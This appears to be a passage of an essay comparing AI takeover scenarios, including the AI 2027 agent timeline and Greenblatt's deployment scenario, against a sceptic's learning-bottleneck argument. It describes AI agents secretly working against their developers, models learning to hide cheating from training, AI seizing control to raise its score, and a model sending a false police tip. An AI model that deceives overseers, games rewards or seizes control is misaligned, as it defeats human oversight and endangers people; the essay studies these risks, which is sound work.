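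| Model | Date in the scenario | Main sources of experience | Resulting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Coding and web-browsing environments | Speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%; good at hacking |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Synthetic data, paid recordings of people doing long tasks, and RL on games, coding and research | Triples algorithmic progress; might be able to survive on hacked servers |
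| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Learning from its own best work, then research challenges shared by about a thousand copies | Superhuman at coding |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Long tasks for large teams of copies, mostly in simulations, and some real AI research | Better than any human at AI research |

OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on the recordings, which is a version of the expensive data collection that Reed thinks would be necessary. The scenario also includes some of the sceptics' bottlenecks. Agent-3 learns research judgement slowly because feedback takes a long time, and a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much the agents can speed up progress.

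The boldest step comes after coding is automated, when OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to build environments for training its weaker skills. Nine months later, in December 2027, the company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This requires the kind of transfer that Reed doubts. The agents would have to design good practice tasks for skills they don't yet have and grade the results correctly. Experiments so far show transfer between related software tasks, but none comes close to showing transfer from AI research to every kind of human work.

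The scenario's earlier steps look more realistic. In the story, AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026. Algorithms account for about half of all progress in *AI 2027*, so overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 imply a similar speed-up of about 1.8 times on well-specified tasks, with wide uncertainty. Kokotajlo and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely year for these developments, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

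OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house for months, which makes the third premise more plausible. But people do get a warning when researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and a whistleblower tells the press. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so some of the company's leaders want to continue. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because as long as it seems trustworthy, the company keeps giving it more responsibility and lets it design its successor.

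### Scenarios that begin with wide deployment

In other scenarios, AI systems take over only after years of work throughout the economy. The interaction bottleneck doesn't rule these out, because the systems get all the real-world experience that the sceptics say they need. Cotra's more likely scenario is one example, and Greenblatt described another on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

In Greenblatt's scenario, developers train models partly on real work. When they catch a model cheating, they train it not to, but cheating that nobody notices still earns a high score. Some models learn to be honest, while others learn to hide their cheating for longer. Cheating becomes rarer but more serious. Eventually AI systems run laboratories, companies and large numbers of robots, and some of them find that seizing control is an easier way to get a high score than doing a very hard job honestly.

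Reed would consider it great news if superintelligence depended on slow and expensive deployment. Deployment gives people more time and evidence, which makes the third premise less likely. But it also makes the second premise nearly certain, if "cheap practice" is replaced with "any practice". With illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.25, the product is 0.119, almost the same as the original 0.125. Whether slow learning makes a catastrophe less likely overall depends on how much better people respond when they have more warning.

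AI systems would probably cause smaller disasters long before a takeover, and Patel expects society to demand a solution if, say, an AI killed 1,000 people to raise a company's quarterly profits. This is a good reason to expect some response, since deaths on that scale are hard to miss. Hidden cheating is more likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, even though it had records of what its model did.
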